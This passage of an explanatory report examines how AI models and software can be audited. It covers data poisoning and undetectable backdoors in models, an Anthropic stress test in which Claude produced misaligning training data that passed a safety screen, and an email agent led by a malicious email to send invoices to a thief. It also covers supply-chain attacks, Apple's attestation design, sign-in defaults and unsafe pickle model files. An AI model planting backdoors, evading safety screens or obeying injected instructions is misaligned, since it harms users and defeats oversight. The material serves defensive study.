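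### Trained as declared, and still unsafe

Even a complete audit of all 80,957 steps would prove only that Gensyn trained Open-1B as it declared. That would rule out some serious kinds of cheating, such as training on undisclosed data to plant a back door, but it wouldn't show that the declared data was harmless.

Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit lets someone be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That seems too strong. The auditor can be certain which documents went into the training, but she still has to work out what the model learned from them. About 80% of Open-1B's data comes from web pages, and the team relied mainly on filters applied by the people who had assembled the collections. If someone had planted malicious pages that got through those filters, every replay of the training would reproduce their effect. Xia and colleagues likewise say their audit is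 not meant to catch harmful data that the client openly agreed to use.

A few hundred planted documents can affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number hardly changed with model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is a fairly harmless response, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a larger model something more complicated.

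Open-1B's data has 332 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 1.3 million. An auditor who read a million documents at random would have only a 53% chance of seeing at least one, and she might not recognise it. Published data is much more useful once someone has noticed the strange behaviour, because researchers can then search for the phrase. But Zingg and colleagues point out that finding poisoned documents doesn't prove the developer put them there, since someone else may have planted them on the web.

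Automated screening would cover far more documents than human readers can, but it can also fail. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, in which Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against a safety screen, and given enough attempts it produced data that passed the screen and still misaligned the model. This was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't show how often such data occurs in practice. But passing a screen is weak evidence that data is safe when an attacker has been able to practise against that screen. Anyone can do this if a developer publishes the filtering code.

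Inspecting the weights has a limit that is mathematical as well as practical. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied a client who hires an untrusted company to train a classifier, for example one that approves loans. The company wants to plant a back door that lets it change the decision on any application with a slight alteration. The researchers proved two results:

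- If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a back door to any classifier such that nobody who can only submit inputs will find a case in which it behaves differently from the honest version.
- For certain simple models, the back door can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

"Hidden" here means that no efficient method can tell the two versions apart. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The stronger result covers models with a single layer of randomly chosen features. Nobody has proved the same for large language models, and most real back doors are probably much easier to find than these.

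The stronger result also requires the company to tamper with the random numbers it uses in training. Open-1B's random numbers come from a public formula with the seed 42, which leaves very little room for tampering. Replayable training would therefore probably block this attack, though not an attack through poisoned data.

### What openness revealed about power-grid models

Open models have already made some useful audits possible. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) examined models that help run power grids. A grid operator must decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding equipment limits. Calculating this exactly is slow, so researchers train models to approximate the answer.

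The right answer shouldn't depend on how a file describes the grid. For example, renumbering the grid's connection points shouldn't change how much each generator should produce. Peng and Nair defined 13 changes of this kind and tested 17 configurations on them. Two were released models with trained weights, and the rest were untrained designs included for comparison. All 17 failed at least six of the tests.

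Because the released models were open, the researchers could look for the cause of the failures. They compared each trained model with the same program using random weights. In an overall comparison across five grids, the trained and random versions passed and failed exactly the same tests. This suggests the failures came mostly from the surrounding program and the model's design rather than from anything the model had learned.

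For one of the models, GridSFM-Open, they then read the source code and ran the model on a renumbered grid, replacing one group of intermediate values at a time with values from the run with the original numbering. In one test, replacing the first group barely changed the discrepancy score, from 30.477 to 30.471. Replacing another group lowered it to 0.00005, so that group had to contain most of the problem.

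Peng and Nair traced the failures to a bug in how the program numbered power lines and to three questionable choices in how it prepared the data. One choice relied on the direction of a power flow so close to zero that rounding errors determined its direction. They have not yet tested a repaired version of the model, and other discrepancies remained after the same substitutions.

Someone reading all the code might well have missed these faults. The tests revealed that something was wrong, and the code, weights and public grid data let the researchers find out where. Knowing exactly what correct behaviour looked like helped them a great deal. There is no similarly precise test for whether a language model is safe.

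### Whether full transparency also helps attackers

Zingg and colleagues concluded in their October 2026 review that openness helps attackers, and that publishing the weights helps them most. Someone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety training and use them to devise more effective attacks. Published data and training code can also make attacks more successful.

Defenders can study the same material, but they have trouble acting on what they find. PHP's developers could fix a flaw by changing some code, and site owners could install the new version. Language models have no comparably simple and reliable patch. Zingg and colleagues report that light retraining and attempts to make a model forget something are not robust. Retraining a model from scratch is very expensive, and even then an attacker can keep using the old weights.

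Tse and colleagues agree that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Their framework comes from two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the second of which develops open models. They add that once one person has removed a model's safeguards, she can share the altered copy with everyone else. Users can also accidentally weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning a model on harmless data. But running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the concern there is mostly misuse by well-resourced attackers.

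Openness can discourage honest developers too. Anyone can search published data for copyrighted or personal material, which makes lawsuits more likely. According to Zingg and colleagues, legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data, and some now release most of it rather than all of it.

They recommend judging weights, data and training code separately rather than keeping everything closed, since each helps auditors and attackers to a different degree. A user who distrusts the developer may gain a lot from open data, while one who mainly fears misuse may prefer closed weights. Vetted access, like that under the Digital Services Act, could give auditors much of the same material without giving it to attackers, though a few vetted teams would struggle to replay 80,957 training steps.

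### How far researchers can read the weights

If researchers could read a model's weights as programmers read code, they could look for a back door directly instead of guessing the phrase that triggers it. Interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this goal has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

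Outside auditors can apply similar tools only to models whose weights they have, which excludes the most capable ones. If a tool reports something suspicious, auditors have a specific behaviour to test. A clean report is much less informative, because the tool may have missed or mistranslated the activity that mattered.

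## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof that published code is the code running

An auditor usually reads source code in a public repository, but the user runs a program built from that code or sends requests to a company's server. If someone changes the program after the auditor has read the source, even a perfect audit will miss the change. Similarly, replaying Open-1B's training confirms where the weights came from, but not that a particular server uses them.

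### When the release differs from the repository

In early 2024 someone hid a back door in xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributions download and build. This part was a line in a build script that started a hidden program during the build. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A reviewer who read all the ordinary source code there would have found no instruction to run them.

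The hidden program added the back door only on certain Linux machines, and only when someone was building a package for Debian or distributions that use the RPM format. Freund thinks the attacker probably did this to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Freund found the backdoor while investigating slow remote logins on his test systems, not while auditing xz. The logins were taking about 0.8 seconds to refuse a user instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz's library. The two affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux distributions. Freund concluded that the person who had added the files was probably directly involved, so the difference between the repository and the release was most likely the work of a trusted developer.

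That December, attackers compromised Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes finished packages separately from the source code on GitHub. The attackers added a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. People discovered the attack after noticing that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, according to *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024).

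A more dangerous case followed on 24 March 2026, when attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many companies' language models. The malicious versions stole passwords and cloud access keys. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts the package's downloads at more than 95 million a month. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the attackers bypassed the normal release process and that the GitHub repository was clean. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an upload token that leaked through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process.

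LiteLLM's developers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but they advise anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours that day to check for them. They later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching source code and found no differences. Anyone could have made the same comparison for the malicious versions as soon as they appeared, but users rarely do this before installing a package.

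### Rebuilding a program from its source

A reproducible build lets anyone turn the same source code into an identical program, bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible. The compiler, which translates source code into machine code, may insert the time or the name of the programmer's folder, and two versions of a compiler can produce different machine code. Developers have to remove these variations and record the exact tools they used. Several people can then build the program independently and compare hashes. If the developer's copy has a different hash, either the instructions are incomplete or someone has changed the program.

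A clean rebuild from the repository would have exposed the bad Ultralytics and LiteLLM packages. Rebuilding would have helped less with xz, because distributions built xz from the release archive, and rebuilding from that archive would have reproduced the back door. To find it, rebuilders would have had to start from the repository and explain each difference from the archive. Archives like xz's routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself.

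Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a harder problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker can hide a back door in a compiler without leaving any trace in its source:

1. She changes the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. She makes a second change, so that whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
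3. She compiles this altered source once and installs the result.
4. She deletes both changes from the source.

The source is clean again, but anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets another compiler with the back door. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler doesn't help. Reproducible builds don't help either if everyone starts with the same bad compiler, because they will all get the same bad program. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

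David Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a partial defense against compromised compilers. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the final program matches it bit for bit. An attacker could still pass this test by planting the same malicious code in both compilers, but that is much harder.

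### Signed provenance and public logs

Few users will rebuild everything they install. Signed provenance takes less work to check. The service that builds a package signs a statement of which repository and build instructions it used, and a program that installs the package can verify the signature.

The Ultralytics attackers tampered with a cache of files that the project's build process reused. The first two malicious versions therefore came out of the real build process, and Socket notes that they had valid signed provenance. For two later versions, the attackers used an old upload token that the project had never revoked, and those versions had no provenance. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the provenance records helped investigators tell that the first malicious code must have entered through the repository or the build. The records didn't protect users at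 the time, because installation tools weren't yet checking whether a package had the expected provenance.

In May 2026 attackers again used a project's own release process, publishing 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, which makes components for websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the malicious versions carried valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) adds that the wider campaign also hit packages tied to the AI company Mistral. Provenance shows where a package came from, so it offers little protection once an attacker controls the release process.

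A signature also doesn't stop a developer, or someone who has stolen her key, from signing a special version for one victim. A public append-only log makes such a version harder to hide, because users' software accepts only versions that appear in the log, and anyone can read it.

Many such logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. Altering or removing an old entry changes the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. A dishonest operator could still show one root to the victim and another to everyone else, so people need to compare the roots they receive.

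### Checking a server that nobody outside can see

Someone who sends a request to a company's server has no copy of the program to rebuild or compare. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that many AI companies promise "zero data retention", but their customers have no evidence that the software enforces it. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for others, some involving requests that customers had marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list.

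Hardware attestation can supply some of the missing evidence that a server is running the published code. When the server starts, a protected part of its hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software before it runs. The hardware signs these measurements with a key that ordinary software can't read. The user's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of software it trusts.

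Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service around proof that the published code is the code running. The service, announced in June 2024, handles requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The server has to decrypt a request before a model can answer it, so ordinary end-to-end encryption won't work. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that servers delete the data after answering and that even Apple's administrators can't read it.

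On Apple's own servers, a request from an iPhone works as follows:

1. Before a server enters service, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys. A protected chip component called the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt requests.
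2. When the server starts, it runs only code that Apple has signed, and it can't load more code later. The attestation covers all of this code.
3. The phone asks for available servers without identifying its user. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and Apple's load balancer replies with a small group of servers.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and looks for its measurements in a public log. It won't use a server whose software isn't listed.
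5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
6. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data. Each restart also destroys the encryption keys for the server's storage.

Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, which limits what an attacker gains by breaking into one. If Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 50 (both numbers are invented), one compromised server could decrypt about 0.5% of requests. The attacker also couldn't steer a particular person's requests to that server without defeating other protections.

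This is also a secure default. The phone checks the server on every request and sends the request only if the check passes, so a user who has never heard of attestation gets the same protection as a security researcher.

### Program images and source code

Apple publishes much more about the finished programs than about the source behind them:

| Material | What Apple publishes | What outsiders can do with it |
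|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Those of all code on the servers, in the log | Match a server to a particular release |
| Program images | Every production release | Run the programs and take them apart |
| Start-up and Secure Enclave firmware | Unencrypted copies within the images | Study the lowest layers of the software |
| Source code | Selected security-critical components | Read how those parts work |

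A program image is the machine code that a server runs. It is hard to read, but a researcher can confirm that she is studying the right program by computing the image's measurements and comparing them with the log. Source code is much easier to read, but a researcher who can't build the identical image from it has to trust Apple that the two correspond. Someone could exploit a mismatch between them, as the xz attacker did.

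Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, lists some of the published source code, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the check, and the filter that limits which log messages may leave a server. Apple offers this code under a limited-use licence, so it isn't open source in the usual sense.

Another gap is that Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release's image, although it must add the release's measurements to the log before phones will trust that release. Until the image is published, phones may send data to servers running software that no outsider has examined. If Apple released a malicious version, the record would stay in the log and researchers could later demand the image, but that might be too late to protect the first users.

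Researchers can examine the images in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory. They can check the log's consistency, start a copy of a release, send it requests, and modify or debug its software. Most programs run exactly as they do on a server, though Apple had to adapt the start-up process and the core of the operating system.

Apple also gives skilled researchers a reason to read the code by paying for the vulnerabilities they find. In 2024, it announced rewards of up to $50,000 for accidental disclosure of data and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any privileges.

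### A flaw in a genuine release

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used the research environment to find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program that prepares a server during start-up unpacked downloaded archives without checking where their files would go, so an attacker could write files with full administrator privileges. Selmanaj showed that he could send operational data, including data about AI requests, to a server he controlled. Apple paid him $150,000, as Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) also reports.

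The published source helped explain the failure, because it contained an empty function whose name suggests it validates this part of the configuration. Selmanaj's attack required supplying the server's configuration, which someone sending an ordinary request to Apple Intelligence couldn't do.

Attestation would not have warned users about this flaw, because the faulty program was part of Apple's genuine software and a server running it would have matched the log. But attestation did make the finding more valuable, because Selmanaj was studying the software that phones accept. Someone who finds a flaw in X's published code can't be sure that X runs it.

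### Apple's software on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding requests. The servers there use NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that phones will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system.

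The new design involves more companies, with less reliance on any one of them. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so breaking one vendor's protection would not be enough for an attacker to pass the check. On Apple's own servers, by contrast, Apple designs the chip, certifies the server, writes the software and runs the log.

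Apple also promised to publish the software images for these servers and to let researchers in its bounty programme use live servers in a research mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. But Apple said in June that the Google servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually over a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Apple devices will ask for consent before sending data to the Google servers, according to *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (MacDailyNews, 2026).

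### What similar services let outsiders verify

A small company can build the same kind of check from rented hardware. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe a service from their company, sol pbc, for people whose computers are too old to run the small AI model in its journal app. The company runs the same model for them on Microsoft's cloud. Before sending anything, the app checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, the NVIDIA graphics chip, and a virtual security chip that records which software the machine started. The app also rejects processors with outdated firmware, and it sends nothing if any check fails.

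The app is open source, and each release includes the measurements the app accepts. The company has to publish a new version of the app to make it accept different server software, so the releases serve part of the purpose of Apple's log. Users still have to trust that their installed copy matches the source. The company published a white paper describing known gaps in its design.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a similar service to businesses. Kerner (2026) reported in September, in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, that the company planned to open all the software that serves the model so that independent auditors could check that the software doesn't record or leak data. That would go further than Apple, which publishes only selected source code. Auditors would also need to link the source code to the running servers' measurements, ideally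 through a reproducible build.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a planned memory for Google's Private AI Compute that would follow a user across devices. This memory would make the service harder to verify. When a service deletes everything after each answer, a malicious update can steal only the requests that arrive while it is running, but if the service stores years of personal information, the update could expose all of it at once. Outsiders would need to verify how the keys to that information pass from one version of the software to the next, as well as what the current version does.

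Apple may face a milder form of this problem. The policy tracker ConductAtlas has recorded a newer table of contents for Apple's security guide. It lists an agent that keeps "bounded cross-request state" over a conversation. How much data the agent keeps, and for how long, matters more to users than whether Apple still calls the service stateless.

### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. Programs on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from how long an operation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Someone with physical access may be able to tamper with a chip or intercept its connection to memory. An attacker who extracts a signing key can claim to be running approved software while running something else. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses through firmware updates, so sol pbc's app requires a minimum firmware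 version.

Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker could break into some Private Cloud Compute servers. It designed its protections to make such attacks expensive on a large scale and useless for targeting a particular person. Researchers can't inspect the physical servers from a Mac, so they must rely on Apple's account of its hardware checks and on outside examiners. Apple has commissioned an independent examination of its controls over how it prepares the servers.

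Users also depend on the iPhone's operating system, which makes the comparison with the log. Apple writes that system and could send an update that skips the comparison. Researchers examine iPhones closely and might notice such an update if Apple sent it to everyone, but they would find it much harder to spot one sent to a single phone. Private Cloud Compute therefore protects users better against intruders and rogue employees than against Apple itself.

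### A verified server can run a badly behaved model

Even perfect attestation would show only which software a server is running. If the email agent used a server that ran exactly the approved software and kept no copy of the email, its model could still follow the instructions in the malicious email and return the command that sends the invoices to a thief.

A back door in the model's weights would be just as invisible. Apple protects its model files from tampering the same way it protects its code, which can show that nobody has replaced them since approval. But a hash can't distinguish a well-behaved model from a harmful one that the developer approved by mistake. Apple's research environment lets people run demonstration models, which helps them test the surrounding software but not judge how the production model behaves.

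ConductAtlas's copy of the contents list includes settings that Apple can change while a server is running, so an auditor needs to know everything those settings can make the approved code do.

Attestation could make tests of a model's behaviour more useful. Normally, a researcher who tests a model through a company's service can't prove that customers later receive the same model. If the company published a hash of the tested weights and instructions, and its servers attested to that hash, customers could check that the researcher's results applied to the model answering them. Those results would still cover only the situations she had tested.

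## Two defaults that were changed: sign-in checks and model file loading

By default, an iPhone checks Apple's servers on every request. Many products get safer defaults only after millions of people are already using less safe ones. Google and Microsoft changed the default for signing in to an account, and PyTorch's developers changed the default for opening a model file.

### Two-step verification as an option

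Two-step verification, also called multifactor authentication, requires users to supply something besides a password when they sign in, such as a code from an app or a tap on a phone. This keeps out a thief who has only the password.

Google and Microsoft offered multi-factor authentication as an option for years, and few people used it. A 2015 study by Petsas and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024), found it enabled on 6.39% of the Gmail accounts tested. In 2018 a Google engineer said that more than 90% of active Gmail accounts did not use it, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Lauds 2FA Results* (2022). Weinert (2020) writes in *Introducing security defaults* that, on the most optimistic measurement, only about 9% of users at Microsoft's business customers ever saw a multifactor check, despite "marketing, tweeting,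 and shouting from the rooftops".

These numbers support the claim that most people leave settings alone, for which CISA and its partner agencies gave little data.

### What Google's 50% compares

In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification for people who hadn't asked for it. *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* (Mardini and Kim, 2021) announced that Google would enrol another 150 million users by the end of the year and require 2 million YouTube creators to turn it on. In February 2022, *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and had seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts "among those users".

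Kim's wording suggests that Google compared the same accounts before and after enrolment. But 9to5Google quotes the company as making the comparison with people who were not enrolled, and SC Magazine also reports that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as the others. Either comparison could mislead:

- A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a quiet period for attackers or an improvement in Google's other defences.
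- A comparison with other accounts depends on who Google enrolled. It chose accounts that already had suitable backup methods in place. Their owners may be more careful than average, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also use their accounts more, which could make them better targets and hide some of the benefit.

Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* points out that Google didn't disclose how many accounts attackers had compromised. Without that number, it's impossible to calculate how much harm the change prevented. Halving the rate would save 75,000 of the 150 million accounts a year if attackers had been taking over one in 1,000 annually, but 750 if they had been taking over one in 100,000.

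### Microsoft's comparison groups

Since October 2019, Microsoft has turned on a set of sign-in protections called security defaults for new customer organisations. Every user must register a second factor, and Microsoft asks for it mainly when someone signs in from a new device or app. The settings also block old programs that can't handle a second factor. By January 2020, more than 60,000 new organisations had these settings, and only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use Microsoft's more advanced controls. Microsoft says on its website that 94% of customers on its free plan keep the settings on.

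By May 2022 more than 30 million organisations had security defaults. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reports that they experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Those customers include the protected organisations, and this overlap alone makes the figure understate the gap between protected and unprotected organisations.

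Other differences could exaggerate the figure. The protected organisations were mostly new, and Weinert doesn't state whether the figure is per organisation or per account. A new firm with five accounts gives attackers fewer chances than an old one with 5,000, whatever its settings. But Weinert thinks that organisations without security staff are often the most vulnerable, and many of the protected ones probably had none. The second factor may also not explain the whole reduction, because Microsoft had separately linked blocking the old programs to a 67% lower risk.

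Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft had a clearer comparison group in their later study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). They estimated that from April to September 2022, attackers compromised 0.0079% of business accounts with multifactor sign-in and 1.0071% of those without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

Microsoft can't count compromises directly, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious accounts by hand. The researchers then estimated what share of all compromises this review had caught and used that share to estimate the total.

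The result depends heavily on the scaling. The specialists confirmed 1,525 compromises of accounts with a second factor and 15,195 of accounts without one, a tenfold difference. The researchers in effect multiplied the first count by about 39 and the second by about 466, which increased the difference to more than a hundredfold. Their published rates imply that the two groups were of similar size, so using the same multiplier for both would have given a reduction of about 90%. The separate multipliers may well be correct.

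The study also wasn't randomised. Organisations decided whether to require a second factor, and those that did may have had better security in other ways. Another sample in the study partly avoids this problem. It contained 7,861 accounts that had a second factor. Their passwords had leaked, and attackers had definitely tried to get into the accounts. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's own app failed just under 1% of the time.

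Meyer and colleagues measured how much a second factor protects an account that has one, but the effect of changing the default also depends on how many more accounts end up with one. Suppose the change raises use from 9% to 94%. (Microsoft reported these figures for different groups of customers, so this is only an illustration.) Total compromises would then fall by 92% if a second factor cuts an account's risk by 99%, and by a little under half if it cuts the risk by 50%.

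Google's 50% is far below Microsoft's 99%, perhaps partly because Google already checked suspicious sign-ins on accounts without two-step verification. If those checks were already stopping most attacks, the new default could prevent fewer additional ones. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which such checks and multifactor sign-in stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks.

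Both companies enrolled customers in stages, so they could have chosen at random whom to enrol first and compared them with those still waiting. This would have taken little extra work and settled most of these questions. Still, a company's comparison groups would have to be badly mismatched for the true benefit to be close to zero, because an attacker who has only a password needs some way around the second factor.

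Microsoft has since made the settings harder to avoid. In 2022 it extended them to older organisations that had never changed any security settings. Administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it, and each user then had another 14 days to register. Microsoft later removed the users' grace period and now requires multifactor sign-in for all Azure users. The extra step doesn't seem to have driven many people away. When Microsoft tightened security on its consumer accounts between 2014 and 2019, the share of accounts it retained rose by more than 10%.

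### How a model file can run code

Someone who downloads a trained model usually thinks of it as data, like a photograph. But many models come in pickle, the built-in format that the programming language Python uses to save objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. Three kinds of instruction are enough for an attack:

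1. Import a function by name.
2. Put some values on a stack, as input for the function.
3. Call the function with those values.

Honest developers need these instructions because a complicated object may require a special function to rebuild it. An attacker can instead name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply her own command. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a model file that begins with a command to delete everything on the victim's computer. Real attackers are usually subtler. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

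Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each tensor (a grid of numbers, such as one layer's weights) with its name, shape, numeric type and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers. A program that opens the file only has to copy them into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function to call.

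Safetensors is less flexible because its files can't contain the model's design or any custom objects, so the user needs a separate program that can use the numbers. The format also doesn't protect against back doors in the weights themselves.

### The 2023 audit of safetensors

A safe format is of little use if the program that reads it has exploitable bugs. EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to look for them in March 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI, another AI developer, ordered the audit jointly, but doesn't explain how they split the cost. All three agreed to publish the full report.

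Two consultants each spent a week auditing the library's Rust and Python code. They read it, ran automated scanners, and wrote tests that save random data and check that it comes back unchanged. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational, and one whose severity they couldn't determine. They found no way for a safetensors file to run code when someone opens it.

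The most notable problem was that the library ignored extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so that one program would load the harmless model and another would load the malicious one. Testing the file in one program would not show how it behaved in the other. To demonstrate the trick, the auditors made their report a valid PDF that was also a valid ZIP archive containing sample files.

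The header, which is written in a common text format called JSON, caused a similar problem. If a header lists the same tensor twice, some programs keep the first entry, some keep the last, and Hugging Face's own library rejects the file. So two programs could again load different weights from the same file.

Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten problems within about a month. It let the library keep accepting empty tensors because PyTorch and other software produce them and a stricter rule would have broken existing models.

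The problem of undetermined severity was in the script that converts old PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened each pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious model could attack anyone who tried to convert it. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face ran this script on its own servers. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step to the script, and the auditors accepted this as a resolution. Casey and colleagues report that in February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service through the same kind of unsafe loading. The auditors had identified the danger a year earlier, but a warning to people who run the script doesn't protect an automated service.

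EleutherAI emphasised in its announcement that the audit had found no critical flaw that let an attacker run code. The auditors reported "significant flaws" in their summary. Both descriptions are fair, because the flaws were real but much less serious than the one in pickle, which is part of how that format works and cannot be patched.

After the audit, Hugging Face planned to install safetensors automatically with Transformers, its popular library for running models, and to make it the default format for saving models a few months later. Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face's site, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*.

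### Mass conversion by a bot

Hugging Face also offered a tool that converts a model to safetensors and sends its owner a request to add the new file. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 model repositories (online folders, usually for one model each) that people had created before safetensors existed and were still updating in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from owners accepting one of the tool's requests.

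Most owners ignored the requests, though. The tool had sent them to 35,094 repositories, and 83.5% of the requests were still open. Owners accepted 12.7% of requests in 2023 and 30.6% in 2024. Anyone could ask the tool to convert someone else's public model, so many owners received a request they hadn't expected. Some who replied wanted to check that the new file behaved like the old one, and a few reported that it crashed or performed worse.

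Speed helped safetensors spread. EleutherAI says the format can load about 100 times faster than pickle on an ordinary processor. One developer in Casey and colleagues' sample told another that safetensors was more for faster loading than for precaution. Two-step verification had no such advantage because it makes signing in slower.

Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch pickle files. Transformers loads the safetensors file when a repository has both, which reduces the danger, but older programs may still open the pickle file.

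A default format for saving files changes only what honest developers do, because an attacker will choose pickle anyway. To stop her, the program that opens the file has to reject dangerous instructions.

### PyTorch 2.6 and restricted loading

PyTorch had offered restricted loading since 2022, but programmers had to request it with the "weights_only" setting. In this mode, PyTorch calls only functions on a short approved list, mostly those needed to rebuild ordinary tensors. Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, made restricted loading the default (PyTorch, 2025).

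The developers had warned users since version 2.4. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice about the change, mikaylagawarecki mentioned a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance disrupted the training of large models by hiding code in saved checkpoints. Files with plain weights would keep working, but files that contained a whole model object would fail to open, as would many with custom objects or arrays from NumPy, a common mathematics library.

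Users whose files failed to load could either add the functions their file needed to the approved list, with help from the error message, or turn the restrictions off with "weights_only=False". Adding functions is safer, but the user has to judge whether each one is harmless. Turning the restrictions off takes a few seconds and brings back the full danger.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often people would face this choice. They tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle files, and succeeded with 1,426. In 219 of those 1,426 (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that wasn't on the approved list. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

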